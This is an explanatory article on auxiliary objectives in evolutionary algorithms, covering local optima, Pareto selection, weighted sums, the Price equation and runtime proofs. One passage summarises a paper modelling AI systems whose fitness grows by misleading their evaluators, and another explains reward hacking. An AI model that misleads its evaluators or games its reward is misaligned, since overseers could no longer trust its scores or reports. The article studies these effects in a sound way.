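# Auxiliary proxy objectives in evolutionary search: when they help escape local optima and when they distort the result

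## Evolutionary search, local optima and secondary objectives

Evolutionary algorithms are optimisation methods modelled on natural selection. They keep a set of candidate solutions, score each one, and build new candidates by altering and recombining those that score well. Engineers use them for timetables, control systems, software settings and other problems where they can measure how good a candidate is but have no formula for improving it. A well-known weakness is that the search often settles on a solution that no small change improves, even when much better ones exist.

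One remedy for local optima is an auxiliary objective, a second measure that influences which candidates the algorithm keeps but is not valued for its own sake. Examples are how unusual a candidate's behaviour is and how short its program is. An auxiliary objective can get a search out of a local optimum, but it can also fill the population with candidates that do well on the second measure rather than on the intended goal.

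### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

Fogel and Holland in the United States and Rechenberg and Schwefel in Germany developed evolutionary search separately in the 1960s. Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* treats the resulting methods as variants of one scheme.

*The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on evolving neural networks, uses the example of making a robot fetch a ball. The algorithm starts with a population of, say, 100 random controllers. It runs each one and scores it by how close the robot got to the ball. This score is the task reward, f, which much of the literature calls fitness. Scoring takes about 99% of the computing time in most real problems, by Eiben and Schoenauer's estimate, so researchers usually measure the computation a search uses by its number of evaluations.

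Next the algorithm selects parents. In tournament selection, a common method, it draws a few candidates at random, takes the best of them, and repeats this until it has enough parents. Tournament size sets the selection pressure, which is how much a high score raises a candidate's chance of becoming a parent. In 100 tournaments drawn from a population of 100, the top scorer wins about two if each tournament has two candidates, and about ten if each has ten.

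The parents then produce offspring. Recombination, or crossover, joins parts of two parents. If the controllers are strings of bits, cutting 111111 and 000000 after the second bit and swapping the tails gives 110000 and 001111. Mutation makes a small random change, such as flipping one bit.

Finally, the algorithm scores the offspring and decides which candidates stay. Some versions replace all the parents. Others let parents and offspring compete for places, so the best score in the population never falls, a property called elitism. A candidate can be chosen as a parent many times, but this step is harsher because it permanently removes any candidate that loses its place.

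Selection reduces the population's diversity, and mutation and recombination increase it again. If selection is too strong, the candidates cluster in one small region and the algorithm uses its evaluations on near-copies. Eiben and Schoenauer describe this as premature convergence, and it does the most harm when better solutions lie elsewhere.

### Local optima, plateaus and deception

Picture six candidates in a row, where a small change moves the search one position to the left or right.

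| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward f | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

A search starts at position 1, moves one step at a time and never accepts a lower score. It moves to position 2, where f rises from 1 to 3. Both neighbours score lower, so the search stops there and never reaches position 5, where f is 5. Position 2 is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it but a better candidate exists elsewhere. *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (Tanaka, Takadama and Sato, 2026) uses a slightly broader definition, which also counts the best candidate overall as a local optimum.

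A search that always moves to the better neighbour ends at position 2 if it starts anywhere from position 1 to 3, and at position 5 if it starts anywhere from position 4 to 6. These two sets of starting points are basins of attraction.

Real algorithms have many starting points and can make larger jumps, but this helps only to a limited extent. For example, if mutation flips each bit of a 100-bit string with probability 1/100, a jump that requires flipping three particular bits and no others occurs about once in 2.65 million tries. The search could instead flip those bits in stages, but selection tends to remove the low-scoring candidates in between.

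If the rewards are instead 1, 3, 3, 3, 5, 4, positions 2 to 4 form a plateau, a connected region of equal scores where f gives no direction. A search that accepts only improvements still stops at position 2. One that also accepts ties will wander back and forth and eventually reach position 5. On a large plateau this can take a very long time, especially if leaving it requires an unlikely series of mutations.

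The landscape in the table is also deceptive, meaning that following higher task reward leads away from the best solution. At position 3, the only step that raises f goes left, but the best candidate lies to the right. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe a deceptive objective as "actively pointing the wrong way". Their everyday example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together. Mazes can be deceptive in the same way. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), a simulated robot in a maze has to move away from the goal to reach it. If f rewards closeness to the goal, selection discards the controllers that have started on the right route.

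Deception can be much more severe than in a row of six. In a two-dimensional test problem from *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, a local maximum with a score of 3 covers most of the space. The best region has an area of only δ², where δ is small, and the path to it goes through candidates that score 1 or 2.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much of the difficulty of evolutionary search comes from deception. Whitley concluded in 1991 that the only challenging problems are those with some deception, while others thought its importance exaggerated. The disagreement is partly about what "deceptive" means. Under Goldberg's original 1987 definition, a problem is deceptive if small pieces that score well do not combine into the best whole. Lehman and Stanley use a broader definition, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm fails to solve it in a reasonable time, which makes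 every hard problem deceptive by definition. The narrower sense, in which higher reward leads the search in the wrong direction, usefully separates deception from plateaus, where the search has no direction to follow.

### What counts as an auxiliary objective

An auxiliary objective, written a, is an extra objective "whose value we do not care about" (Chuan, Chen and Chen, 2026, *Specializing Meta Multi-Objectivization as Baseline for Software Engineering Optimization*). It matters only through its effect on selection. It can measure novelty, which for the ball-fetching robot could be the distance between where a controller ends up and where earlier ones did. It can also measure size, as when someone evolving a predictor of software defects uses accuracy as f and the number of input features as a. Another option is a measured by-product, such as processor load when the real aim is a fast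 response. Chuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which selecting on both response time and processor load led to better response times than selecting on response time alone.

*Unlearning Works Better Than You Think* (Bendahi, Fradin and Lerasle, 2025) studies a standard test function called Jump. For strings of 20 bits and a gap of three, f is the number of ones if that number is from 4 to 16, or exactly 20, and zero otherwise. A string with 16 ones is therefore a local optimum, since strings with 17, 18 or 19 ones score zero and the best string has 20. The auxiliary objective RightBridge equals the number of ones when there are at least 16, so it rewards each additional one across the gap. Below 16 ones it is zero and gives no guidance.

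Auxiliary objectives are also called helper objectives or helper functions. Turning a single-objective problem into a multi-objective one to make it easier to search is called multi-objectivization, a term that goes back to Knowles and colleagues in 2001. *MMO* (2021) lists helpers made from parts of the original objective, constraints rewritten as objectives, single decision variables, and invented functions with little relation to the task. Tanaka and colleagues use a helper that is independent of the target, a randomly generated function with a single peak.

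Whether a measure is auxiliary depends on its role, and the same measurement can have several roles. Suppose engineers want a server to respond quickly and also record its processor load. If they require the load to stay below 80%, it is a constraint, which separates acceptable candidates from unacceptable ones and gives no credit for reducing the load further. If they pay for processor time and want to know how much speed they would lose with each saving, load is a second goal, and the search should give them a range of compromises. If they use load to guess the response time, because measuring one configuration properly can take up to 166 minutes, it is an estimate that replaces f and is faster to obtain, often called a surrogate. Load is an auxiliary objective only if they still measure response time, let load affect selection, and ignore it when they pick the final answer.

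Unlike a surrogate, which is better the more closely it agrees with f, an auxiliary objective would be useless if it agreed perfectly with f, because it would rank the candidates exactly as f already does.

Designers can also change a measure's role on purpose, for example by letting the search violate a constraint that the final answer must meet. In *Multi-objective approaches in a single-objective optimization environment*, Watanabe and Sakakibara worked on a knapsack problem in which the goal was to choose among 750 items to get the most profit without exceeding a weight limit. They added a second objective, profit under a looser limit, so that the search could pass through overweight selections. At the end, they removed items from any overweight answer until it met the real limit.

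### Pareto dominance

When each candidate has two scores, an algorithm needs a rule for comparing candidates. It could add the scores together, or it could use Pareto dominance, which doesn't require weighting one score against the other. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

In the earlier example with six positions, a second score a can be the position number, a crude measure of progress to the right. Written as (f, a), the first three candidates score (1, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 3). Positions 2 and 3 both dominate position 1, but neither dominates the other, since position 2 is ahead on f and position 3 on a. The Pareto front is the set of score combinations of all candidates that no other candidate dominates. For these three, it consists of (3, 2) and (2, 3).

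Now suppose the search rejects a step only when its current position dominates the new one. It can move from position 2 to position 3, and then to position 4, which scores (1, 4). The next step, to position 5, completes the valley crossing without any change to f. Position 5 scores (5, 5) and dominates every position to its left.

The auxiliary objective a worked because it happened to increase towards the best candidate. If the positions are numbered from the right instead, a runs 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Position 2 then scores (3, 5) and dominates position 3 at (2, 4), so the search moves back and forth between positions 1 and 2 and never gets further. If a is f with its sign reversed, no candidate dominates any candidate with a different f, so the search accepts every step and drifts at random. A useful auxiliary objective has to fall between full agreement and full conflict with f, and Chuan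 and colleagues make a similar balance the main condition for their method.

Adding a second objective therefore doesn't guarantee that a search will escape local optima. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) make the same point about deception in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, and Lehman and Stanley agree. Related work splits the original objective f into parts instead of adding to it. *Multi-objectivization Inspired Metaheuristics for the Sum-of-the-Parts Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) reports that this can make a problem harder as well as easier, because some candidates can no longer be ranked against each other, which removes some local optima but also creates new plateaus.

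Watanabe and Sakakibara state one minimum requirement, that the best solution to the original problem must remain Pareto optimal in the new one. Keeping f unchanged and adding a as a second objective meets this requirement when a single candidate has the highest f, because no other candidate can dominate it. Splitting f into parts does not guarantee this.

### Choosing parents and choosing the answer

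In the successful walk above, the search does not stay at position 5, because position 6 scores (4, 6), which position 5 does not dominate. The search may well be at position 6 when time runs out, but this does no harm if the algorithm records every position it visits and returns the one with the highest f.

An evolutionary algorithm uses scores to decide which candidates survive and become parents during the run, and which candidate to return at the end. An auxiliary objective belongs only in the decisions during the run. Tanaka and colleagues' algorithm uses both the target and auxiliary functions to decide which steps are allowed, then returns the best stored candidate by the target function alone. *Multiobjectivization of Local Search* (Steinhoff, Kerschke and colleagues, 2020) separates the two decisions even more clearly. Its auxiliary objective is a bowl-shaped function whose lowest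 point is fixed in advance, and the search runs until it reaches that point. Since the final position is known before the search starts, the useful output is the stored path, from which the user picks the best point by the original objective.

An auxiliary objective can still hinder the search when the answer is picked by f. Chuan and colleagues point out that a plain two-objective search may use limited evaluations on candidates that do well on a and badly on f. This leaves fewer evaluations for finding candidates that do well on f, and the search can only return a candidate it has visited.

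### Two gaps

A search can go wrong because the auxiliary objective does not match the task reward, or because the task reward does not match the designers' intended goal. People often discuss these two mismatches as if they were one.

In the ball example, suppose the auxiliary objective a is novelty. A controller that drives the robot into an unexplored corner of the room scores well on a but badly on the task reward f. This gap between the two objectives wastes evaluations, but if the final controller is chosen by f, this one won't be selected as long as the search has found a better one.

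A controller that drives up to the ball and parks scores very well on f, which measures only how close the robot got, but the ball stays where it was. Choosing by f does not protect against this gap between task reward and intended goal, because f is the flawed measure. Raising a score without serving the intended goal is called reward hacking. It is a form of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. An auxiliary objective can make the problem worse even when it works exactly as intended, because a search that escapes local optima of f more often will find more candidates with high f, including those that do not serve the intended goal.

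*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a simple mathematical model of this gap, in which an AI system's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from misleading the evaluator. (The paper calls the latter deception, in the ordinary sense, which is unrelated to deceptive landscapes.) The model assumes that a system can have any amount of either, independently of the other, and the paper proves that evolution then maximises both. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If skill at misleading came at the expense of capability, selection would have to trade one against the other. The paper adds that replacing human judgement with objective criteria could remove the selection pressure to mislead people in particular, but would not eliminate reward hacking.

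## How a secondary objective changes which candidates reproduce

An auxiliary objective a affects selection only through a rule that combines it with the task reward f. An algorithm can add the two scores, use a only to break ties, compare candidates by Pareto dominance, switch between f and a from step to step, or maximise one score while requiring a minimum on the other. The row of six positions, where a is again the position number, shows how the results differ. A search that uses only f gets trapped at position 2 and misses the best candidate, at position 5.

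### Adding the scores

The simplest rule ranks candidates by a weighted sum of the two objectives, f + λa, where the designer chooses the weight λ. Genetic programming, in which the candidates are computer programs, has long used a negative weight to keep programs short. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) gives the formula as f − c·s, where s is the program's size and c is the penalty per unit of size, and credits the idea to Koza.

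In the row of six, the weighted sums for three values of λ are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| f + 0.5a | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 7 |
| f + a | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| f + 1.5a | 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 12.5 | 13 |

A step from position 2 to position 3 loses one point of f and gains one point of a, so it changes the total by λ − 1. If λ is below 1, the total falls and the search stays trapped. If λ equals 1, positions 2 to 4 tie, and a search that accepts ties can cross them. If λ is above 1, the trap disappears because every step to the right raises the total, but this includes the step from position 5 to position 6, so the best candidate no longer has the highest total.

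A search that stores the candidate with the highest f still returns position 5, but one that returns the candidate with the highest total returns position 6.

The two thresholds are equal here because f drops by one point per step both in the valley and beyond the peak. If position 6 scored 3 instead of 4, any λ between 1 and 2 would remove the trap and leave position 5 with the highest total. But to pick such a weight in advance, a designer would have to know the landscape's shape beyond the local optimum. The right weight also depends on the scale of a. If a were the position number divided by 10, λ would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

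### Breaking ties

A more cautious rule ranks candidates by f and uses a only to break ties. Researchers call this lexicographic selection because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

This rule doesn't help in the row of six, because no two neighbours have the same f. It matters a great deal on the plateau version, where the rewards are 1, 3, 3, 3, 5 and 4. If a is the position number, each step to the right across the plateau wins its tie, so the search moves straight across instead of wandering. If a is minus the position number, each step to the right loses its tie, so the search stays at position 2 forever. With f alone, it would eventually have wandered across.

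Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) proved in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* that the same thing can happen in genetic programming when ties between equally good programs go to the smaller one. In one of their test problems, a program gets credit for a variable only if it contains at least c more positive than negative copies of that variable. Adding positive copies one at a time doesn't improve the score until the last one, and the tie-break can reject each earlier copy because it makes the program larger. A search that makes one small change at a time may therefore never finish, whereas in their experiments the same search without the tie-break solved the problem efficiently. On another of their problems, the search is efficient only with the tie-break, because without it the programs fill up with redundant parts.

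Exact ties are rare when f is a measured quantity such as an error rate. One solution is to treat two candidates as tied unless their values of f differ by more than a set tolerance. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives a typical tolerance of 0.01 to 0.05 for scores between 0 and 1, and argues that users find a tolerance easier to set than a weight.

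On that scale, each one-point drop in the row of six is 0.25, so a typical tolerance would leave the trap in place. A tolerance of 0.3 would remove it. The search would then go from position 2 to position 4, losing 0.5 in total, because each of the two steps would count as a tie. A tolerance therefore limits the loss in a single comparison but not the total over several. The search would also continue from position 5 to position 6, as it does with a large λ.

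### Pareto selection

Pareto selection needs no weight. In *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?*, Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues (2007) analyse a simple algorithm of this kind, Global SEMO, whose population can grow and shrink. The algorithm picks a random member and mutates it. The offspring joins the population unless an existing member dominates it, and if it joins, it replaces every member that it dominates or that has identical scores.

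Suppose this algorithm starts at position 1 and each mutation moves one place left or right. It finds position 2, which replaces position 1. Positions 3 and 4 then join because no member dominates them. The population is now positions 2, 3 and 4, so the algorithm can breed from the bottom of the valley at position 4 while keeping the local optimum at position 2. When an offspring of position 4 lands on position 5, it dominates all three and removes them. Position 6 joins last. The final population is positions 5 and 6, and choosing between them by f returns position 5.

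Positions 3 and 4 served as stepping stones and disappeared once they were no longer needed. Under a weighted sum, all of positions 2, 3 and 4 are worth keeping only when λ is exactly 1, where they tie. Position 2 scores highest of the three when λ is below 1, position 4 scores highest when λ is above 1, and position 3 is never the single best.

Keeping stepping stones slows the search. If steps left and right are equally likely, Global SEMO needs 12 offspring on average to get from position 2 to position 5, while a single-candidate search with λ above 1 needs six. Global SEMO takes longer because it keeps breeding from positions whose neighbours it has already evaluated. Chuan and colleagues try to reduce the search effort devoted to the auxiliary objective by applying Pareto dominance to f + wa and f − wa, where w is the weight, instead of to f and a.

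Brockhoff and colleagues explain the effect of adding an objective a to f by how it changes which pairs of candidates an algorithm can rank. If f and a rank two candidates in opposite orders, the pair becomes incomparable. If f ties them and a does not, the pair gains a ranking. Either change can help or harm the search. In the row of six, f ranks position 2 above position 3, which leads the search in the wrong direction, so losing that ranking helps. But f also ranks position 5 above position 6, and losing that ranking lets a worse candidate stay in the population. Brockhoff and colleagues also prove that an added objective can make the same problem faster or slower to solve.

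With more objectives, incomparable pairs of candidates become more common, so selection can rely on dominance less often. Brockhoff and colleagues cite Winkler's proof that adding randomly generated objectives increases the number of incomparable solutions.

### Why the best candidate can be on the front and still out of reach

A candidate that alone has the highest f is always on the Pareto front of f and a. If finitely many candidates tie for the highest f, the ones with the highest value of a are on the front, because any candidate that dominated them would also have to be in the tie and have a higher value of a.

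Global SEMO also never loses the best f it has found, because it deletes a member only when an offspring is at least as good on both scores. An algorithm with a fixed population size needs an extra safeguard, because the front may contain more candidates than the population can hold.

These guarantees apply to the best candidate only once the algorithm has generated it, and don't help the algorithm find it. If a is minus the position number, position 2 dominates position 3, just as it did when the positions were numbered from the right. Position 5 is still on the front of the full set of six, together with positions 1 and 2. But a search that starts at position 1 or 2 discards position 3 every time, so it can't reach position 5 by moving one place at a time and would need a lucky larger jump.

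### Switching between objectives

An algorithm can also use one score at a time. Suppose it tosses a coin for each offspring to decide whether to evaluate it with f or a. At position 2, the search accepts a step to the right whenever it uses a. When it uses f, it can move back from position 3 to position 2, so getting from position 2 to position 5 takes 18 offspring on average. After that, it moves back and forth between positions 5 and 6.

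In *Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Selection of Auxiliary Objectives*, Petrova and Buzdalova (2017) studied a method that chooses the objective with a learning algorithm instead of a coin flip. At each step the learner picks the objective used to evaluate the offspring, and its reward is the resulting change in f. They tested it with auxiliary objectives that switch from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, partway through the run. In the original method, picking a harmful objective could lose the best solution found so far, and the search then needed many steps to recover. They fixed this by rejecting any offspring with a lower f, whichever objective is in use.

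One of Petrova and Buzdalova's test functions, f, divides the number of ones in a string by k and rounds down, so it stays flat until the search has gained several ones. The search can also use two auxiliary objectives, one rewarding ones and the other rewarding zeros, which swap roles at some point in the run. A version of the fixed method that learns nothing from rejected offspring needs 1.5 times as many evaluations as a search on f alone, because it picks the objective that rewards zeros a third of the time. When Petrova and Buzdalova let the learner count those rejections as mistakes and occasionally try a random objective, it beat the search on f alone if the swap came halfway through the run. If the swap came near the end, the version that ignored rejections did better.

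Rejecting every fall in f protects the best solution and works on plateaus like these, but it would also prevent the step from position 2 to position 3, so the search could not cross a valley.

### Setting a minimum

Petrova and Buzdalova's fix amounts to a minimum on f that rises whenever f does. An algorithm can instead set the minimum in advance and maximise a among the candidates that meet it. In the row of six, a minimum of 1 lets the search move from position 2 to position 6, and it can store position 5 on the way. A minimum of 2 excludes position 4, so the search stops at position 3. For the search to cross the valley, the minimum must be no higher than the valley's lowest point, which designers usually don't know.

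Another option is to set a minimum for a and maximise f. If a must be at least 4, only positions 4 to 6 qualify, and maximising f from any of them leads directly to position 5. The search then needs a starting point that meets the minimum, or a separate way to find one. Google Cloud suggests this kind of rule in its guide to AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs using language models. Repeating the search with different minimums traces out the Pareto front.

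### The Price equation

An auxiliary objective changes how many offspring each candidate has. George Price's equation, originally meant for biological evolution, gives the effect on the population's average task reward.

Suppose a candidate makes up a share q of the parents and has w offspring on average. After selection, its share is q × w / (mean w). Let z be anything measurable about a candidate. Its new average is the sum of q × w × z over all candidates, divided by mean w. Subtracting the old average gives

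change in mean z from selection = Cov(w, z) / (mean w)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if candidates with more offspring tend to have higher z and negative if they tend to have lower z. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the full version, which has a second term for the average difference between parents and their offspring. In an evolutionary algorithm, that difference comes from mutation and recombination.

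Now let offspring numbers be proportional to f + λa, and let z be f. The covariance of f + λa with f is the variance of f plus λ times the covariance of f and a, so

change in mean f from selection = (Var f + λ Cov(f, a)) / (mean f + λ mean a)

When λ is zero, the change in average f equals the variance of f divided by the mean of f. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives this case as a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Since a variance is never negative, proportional selection on f alone cannot lower the average f. When λ is positive, the average can fall only if f and a are negatively correlated in the current population.

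Take four candidates in equal numbers:

| Candidate | f | a | f + 0.5a | f + a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Mean f is 2.5, mean a is 2, the variance of f is 1.25 and the covariance of f and a is −1.75. Selection on f alone would raise mean f by 1.25/2.5, or 0.5. At λ = 0.5, mean f changes by (1.25 − 0.875)/3.5, a rise of about 0.107. At λ = 1, it changes by (1.25 − 1.75)/4.5, a fall of about 0.111. Mean f stays the same at λ = 1.25/1.75, or about 0.71.

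These figures assume that offspring numbers are proportional to the total score. Tournament selection uses only the order of the scores, so it can react much more strongly. With tournaments of two candidates, drawn with replacement and with ties broken at random, mean f rises by 0.56 at λ = 0.5 and falls by 0.5 at λ = 1. The general formula, Cov(w, f)/(mean w), still gives the change in mean f, but w now comes from the chance of winning a tournament.

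The same equation can help set the weight. *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) uses it to recalculate the size penalty during a run so that average program size follows a chosen target. If a program with fitness f and size s produces offspring in proportion to f − c·s, selection leaves average size unchanged when c equals Cov(f, s)/Var(s). This value changes with the population, so a constant c gives only partial control over size. In experiments, recalculating the penalty kept average size close to its target, even when the target grew during some phases and shrank during others.

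### When a fall in task reward is the price of escape

Suppose half the population is at position 2 of the row and half at position 3, and a is the position number. Selection then changes mean f by 0.1 × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). If λ is above 1, selection favours the stepping stone at position 3 and mean f falls; otherwise neither happens. With just these two kinds of candidate, the first effect cannot occur without the second.

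The fall is worthwhile only if it leads to better candidates. Once the population consists of positions 4 and 5, selection raises mean f at any positive λ, because both f and a are higher at position 5. But selection only redistributes existing candidates, so the first candidate at position 5 has to come from a mutation of position 4. The gain from that mutation belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

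*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* makes a similar point about lines of descent. In its model, temporarily less fit descendants may be necessary for later success, and whether a line lasts depends on the long-run growth of its descendants rather than the fitness of its first member.

However, a fall in mean f is not evidence that the search is escaping. A step from position 5 to position 6 loses one point of f and gains one point of a, just as a step from position 2 to position 3 does, but it leads nowhere better. The Price equation covers a single generation and cannot be used to distinguish a useful detour from a wasteful one. Frank notes that its general form lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds of selection, so predicting further ahead requires adding a model of how offspring arise.

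### Weights that cannot change the winner

Designers can choose λ small enough that the auxiliary objective never gives a worse candidate the highest total. Suppose the highest task reward f exceeds every lower value by at least δ, and a varies by at most R across all candidates. A worse candidate is then at least δ behind on f and can gain at most λR from a, so it can't catch up if λ is below δ/R. If several candidates share the highest f, the one among them with the highest a has the highest total.

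In the row of six, position 5 has the best task reward, 1 higher than the next best, and a varies by 5, so any λ below 0.2 is safe. Position 5 keeps the highest total up to λ = 1, because its only real competitor, position 6, is just one unit higher on a. The bound of 0.2 is more cautious because it uses only the range of a, not which candidate has which value, and so must cover the worst case.

A safe weight may be too small to help the search escape. Here, crossing the valley takes a λ of at least 1, but the safe limit is 0.2. If position 5 scored 12 instead of 5, its lead would be 8 and the safe limit would rise to 1.6. Any λ between 1 and 1.6 would then make every step from position 2 to position 5 an improvement and keep position 5 ranked first. A safe weight can remove a valley only if the valley is shallow compared with the best candidate's lead.

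If δ is instead the smallest gap between any two different values of f, a weight below δ/R preserves the whole ranking by f, and a only breaks ties. This is a standard technique in optimisation. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) states that, for linear programs, a weighted sum has exactly the same best solutions as a strict order of priority if the weight on the higher-priority objectives is large enough. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) chooses weights this way to put completed work ahead of vehicle costs.

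*Dynamic Demand Management for Parcel Lockers* (2024) instead divides the secondary objective by an upper bound on its value, so that its contribution always stays below 1. The paper warns that in large problems the resulting weight can become so small that it causes numerical errors. As an alternative, it suggests optimising the first objective, fixing the result as a constraint, and then optimising the second.

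Google Cloud applies the same idea in the AlphaEvolve guide, using the example of programs that play matches. A score that counts only matches won leaves many programs tied, so the search cannot tell a narrow loser from a hopeless one. The guide therefore recommends

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)

with w below 1. Matches won is a whole number, so the smallest gap is 1, and the share of points runs from 0 to 1, so R is also 1. The limit δ/R is therefore 1. With w = 0.9, a program that wins seven matches and 40% of the points scores 7.36 and beats one that wins six matches and 90% of the points, which scores 6.81. With w = 3, they score 8.2 and 8.7, and the worse program comes first. The guide describes this as a reward hack.

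Keeping w below 1 has the same drawback as any tie-break. If the route to a stronger program goes through one that wins fewer matches, the extra points can never make up for the lost match, so a search that accepts only equal or higher scores will reject the weaker program.

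## Proofs that an added objective can speed up or block a search

The row of six is too small to show how large these effects become on bigger problems. Researchers use runtime analysis, a branch of theoretical computer science, to work out how many evaluations an algorithm needs on average to find the best string of n bits, and how fast that number grows with n. If the number is of order n³, doubling n multiplies it by about eight. If it is of order n² log n, doubling n multiplies it by a little more than four. If it is exponential, it doubles each time n increases by some fixed amount, and the search becomes infeasible well before n reaches 100.

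Brockhoff and colleagues proved that adding an objective can make the same problem faster or slower to solve. Earlier proofs had replaced the original objective with two new ones, but Brockhoff and colleagues kept the task reward f and added an auxiliary objective a, so any change in speed had to come from a.

### Lost rankings and gained rankings

As in the row of six, adding objective a removes the ranking between two solutions when f and a rank them in opposite orders, and creates one when they tie on f but differ on a. Removing a ranking turns a slope into flat ground, which harms the search if the slope led to the optimum and helps if it led to a local optimum. Creating a ranking turns flat ground into a slope, which helps only if the slope leads to the optimum.

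Splitting f into parts can change a search in fewer ways than adding an objective can. According to *Multiobjectivization by decomposition of scalar cost functions*, a split can only create plateaus of incomparable solutions. If f is the sum of its parts, a candidate that dominates another on those parts must also have the higher sum, so it already ranked higher under f.

### A plateau with a path across it

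Brockhoff and colleagues built their proofs on a function with three rules. The string of all ones scores n + 2, which is the optimum. A string made of a block of ones followed by a block of zeros scores n + 1. Every other string scores its number of zeros. For n = 4, this gives:

| Strings | f |
|---|---|
| 1111 | 6 |
| 1000, 1100, 1110 | 5 |
| 0000 | 4 |
| 0100, 0010, 0001 | 3 |
| The five strings with two ones, other than 1100 | 2 |
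| 0111, 1011, 1101 | 1 |

Most strings lie off the path, where f rises with the number of zeros. This slope is deceptive because it leads towards 0000, the string farthest from 1111. The path begins one flip from 0000, at 1000, and runs through 1100 and 1110 to 1111. The first three strings on the path all score 5, forming a plateau where f gives no direction until the last step. The function is artificial, but Brockhoff and colleagues point out that the natural scores for some well-known problems, such as maximum matching, have plateaus with a similar structure.

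They compared the (1+1) EA with Global SEMO, the algorithm from the previous section that keeps every non-dominated candidate it finds. The (1+1) EA keeps a single string. At each step it flips each bit with probability 1/n and accepts the result if f is no lower. Global SEMO uses the same mutation and behaves exactly like the (1+1) EA when f is its only objective, so the comparison is fair.

With the task reward alone, the (1+1) EA needs order n³ evaluations. It usually joins the path a long way from the optimum and then walks at random, because steps forward and back are equally likely and neither changes the reward. A random walk needs order n² moves to cover a distance of order n. Each move takes order n tries, because one of two particular bits must flip and no others, so the total is order n³. Longer jumps don't change the result, because even jumps of two places happen only about n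 times in n³ evaluations, and n random jumps cover a distance of only about √n.

For n = 100, a walk by single flips from the start of the path takes about 1.3 million evaluations on average.

### Adding the number of ones or the number of zeros

Now let a be the number of ones. Off the path, f counts zeros and a counts ones, so strings with different counts become incomparable and the search is no longer drawn towards 0000. On the path, a breaks ties in favour of the string nearer to 1111. These changes both help Global SEMO, which finds the optimum in at most order n² log n evaluations.

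The proof follows the population member with the most ones. An offspring with more ones has the highest value of a so far, so nothing can dominate it and the algorithm always keeps it. The population never holds two strings with the same number of ones, because one of them would dominate or replace the other. It therefore has at most n + 1 members, and the algorithm picks the right parent at least once in n + 1 steps on average. If that parent has k zeros left, flipping any one of them alone produces an offspring with more ones, which takes at most about en/k tries on average, where e is about 2.718. Multiplying these two waits and summing from k = n down to k = 1 gives a total of order n² log n. For n = 100, the total is at most about 142,000 evaluations, roughly a ninth of the number needed with f alone.

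If a is the number of zeros, the time becomes exponential with high probability. Off the path, a agrees with f, so adding it changes nothing. On the path, a breaks every tie in favour of the string nearer to 1000, so the search can no longer drift forwards. It can reach the optimum only by flipping all the remaining zeros in one mutation. A random starting string almost always has at least a third of its bits at zero, and selection then favours strings with more zeros. With n = 100 and 34 zeros left, the chance that a given mutation flips them all is at most 1 in 10⁶⁸.

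In this second case, the string of all ones is still on the Pareto front and the population never has more than three members, so the failure is not caused by too many candidates. *Plateaus can be harder in multi-objective optimization* (Friedrich, Hebbinghaus and Neumann, 2007) proves more generally that several objectives can lead to exponential running times even when the population is small. A later version of the plateau work, *On the effects of adding objectives to plateau functions* (2009), adds experiments showing the same speed-ups and slowdowns in problems that already have more than one objective.

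How much an auxiliary objective helps also depends on the mutation operator. Brockhoff and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same f and a, but with an operator that flips each 1-bit with probability 1/(2 × number of ones) and each 0-bit with probability 1/(2 × number of zeros). On a path string with 10 ones and 90 zeros, this makes a step back about nine times as likely as a step forward. The walk is no longer fair, and the (1+1) EA almost certainly fails to finish in any reasonable time. With the number of ones as a second objective, the search needs at most order n² evaluations using the same operator.

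### Two hard functions that are easier together

The speed-up is open to the objection that a search could ignore the plateau function f and just count ones, since the string with the most ones is the optimum. Such a search doesn't have to divide its attempts among a population, so it needs at most order n log n evaluations, or about 1,400 for n = 100, a hundredth of the bound for the two objectives together. A designer who knew that counting ones would work would not need f, and without that knowledge might just as easily have added the number of zeros.

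Brockhoff and colleagues also prove a result in which neither objective is easy. They pair the plateau function with its mirror image, which swaps the roles of zeros and ones. Off its path, the mirror function's value is the number of ones. For n = 4, the path runs from 0111 through 0011 and 0001 to the optimum at 0000. By symmetry, the (1+1) EA needs order n³ evaluations to optimize either function alone. Global SEMO, given both functions, finds both optima in at most order n² log n evaluations.

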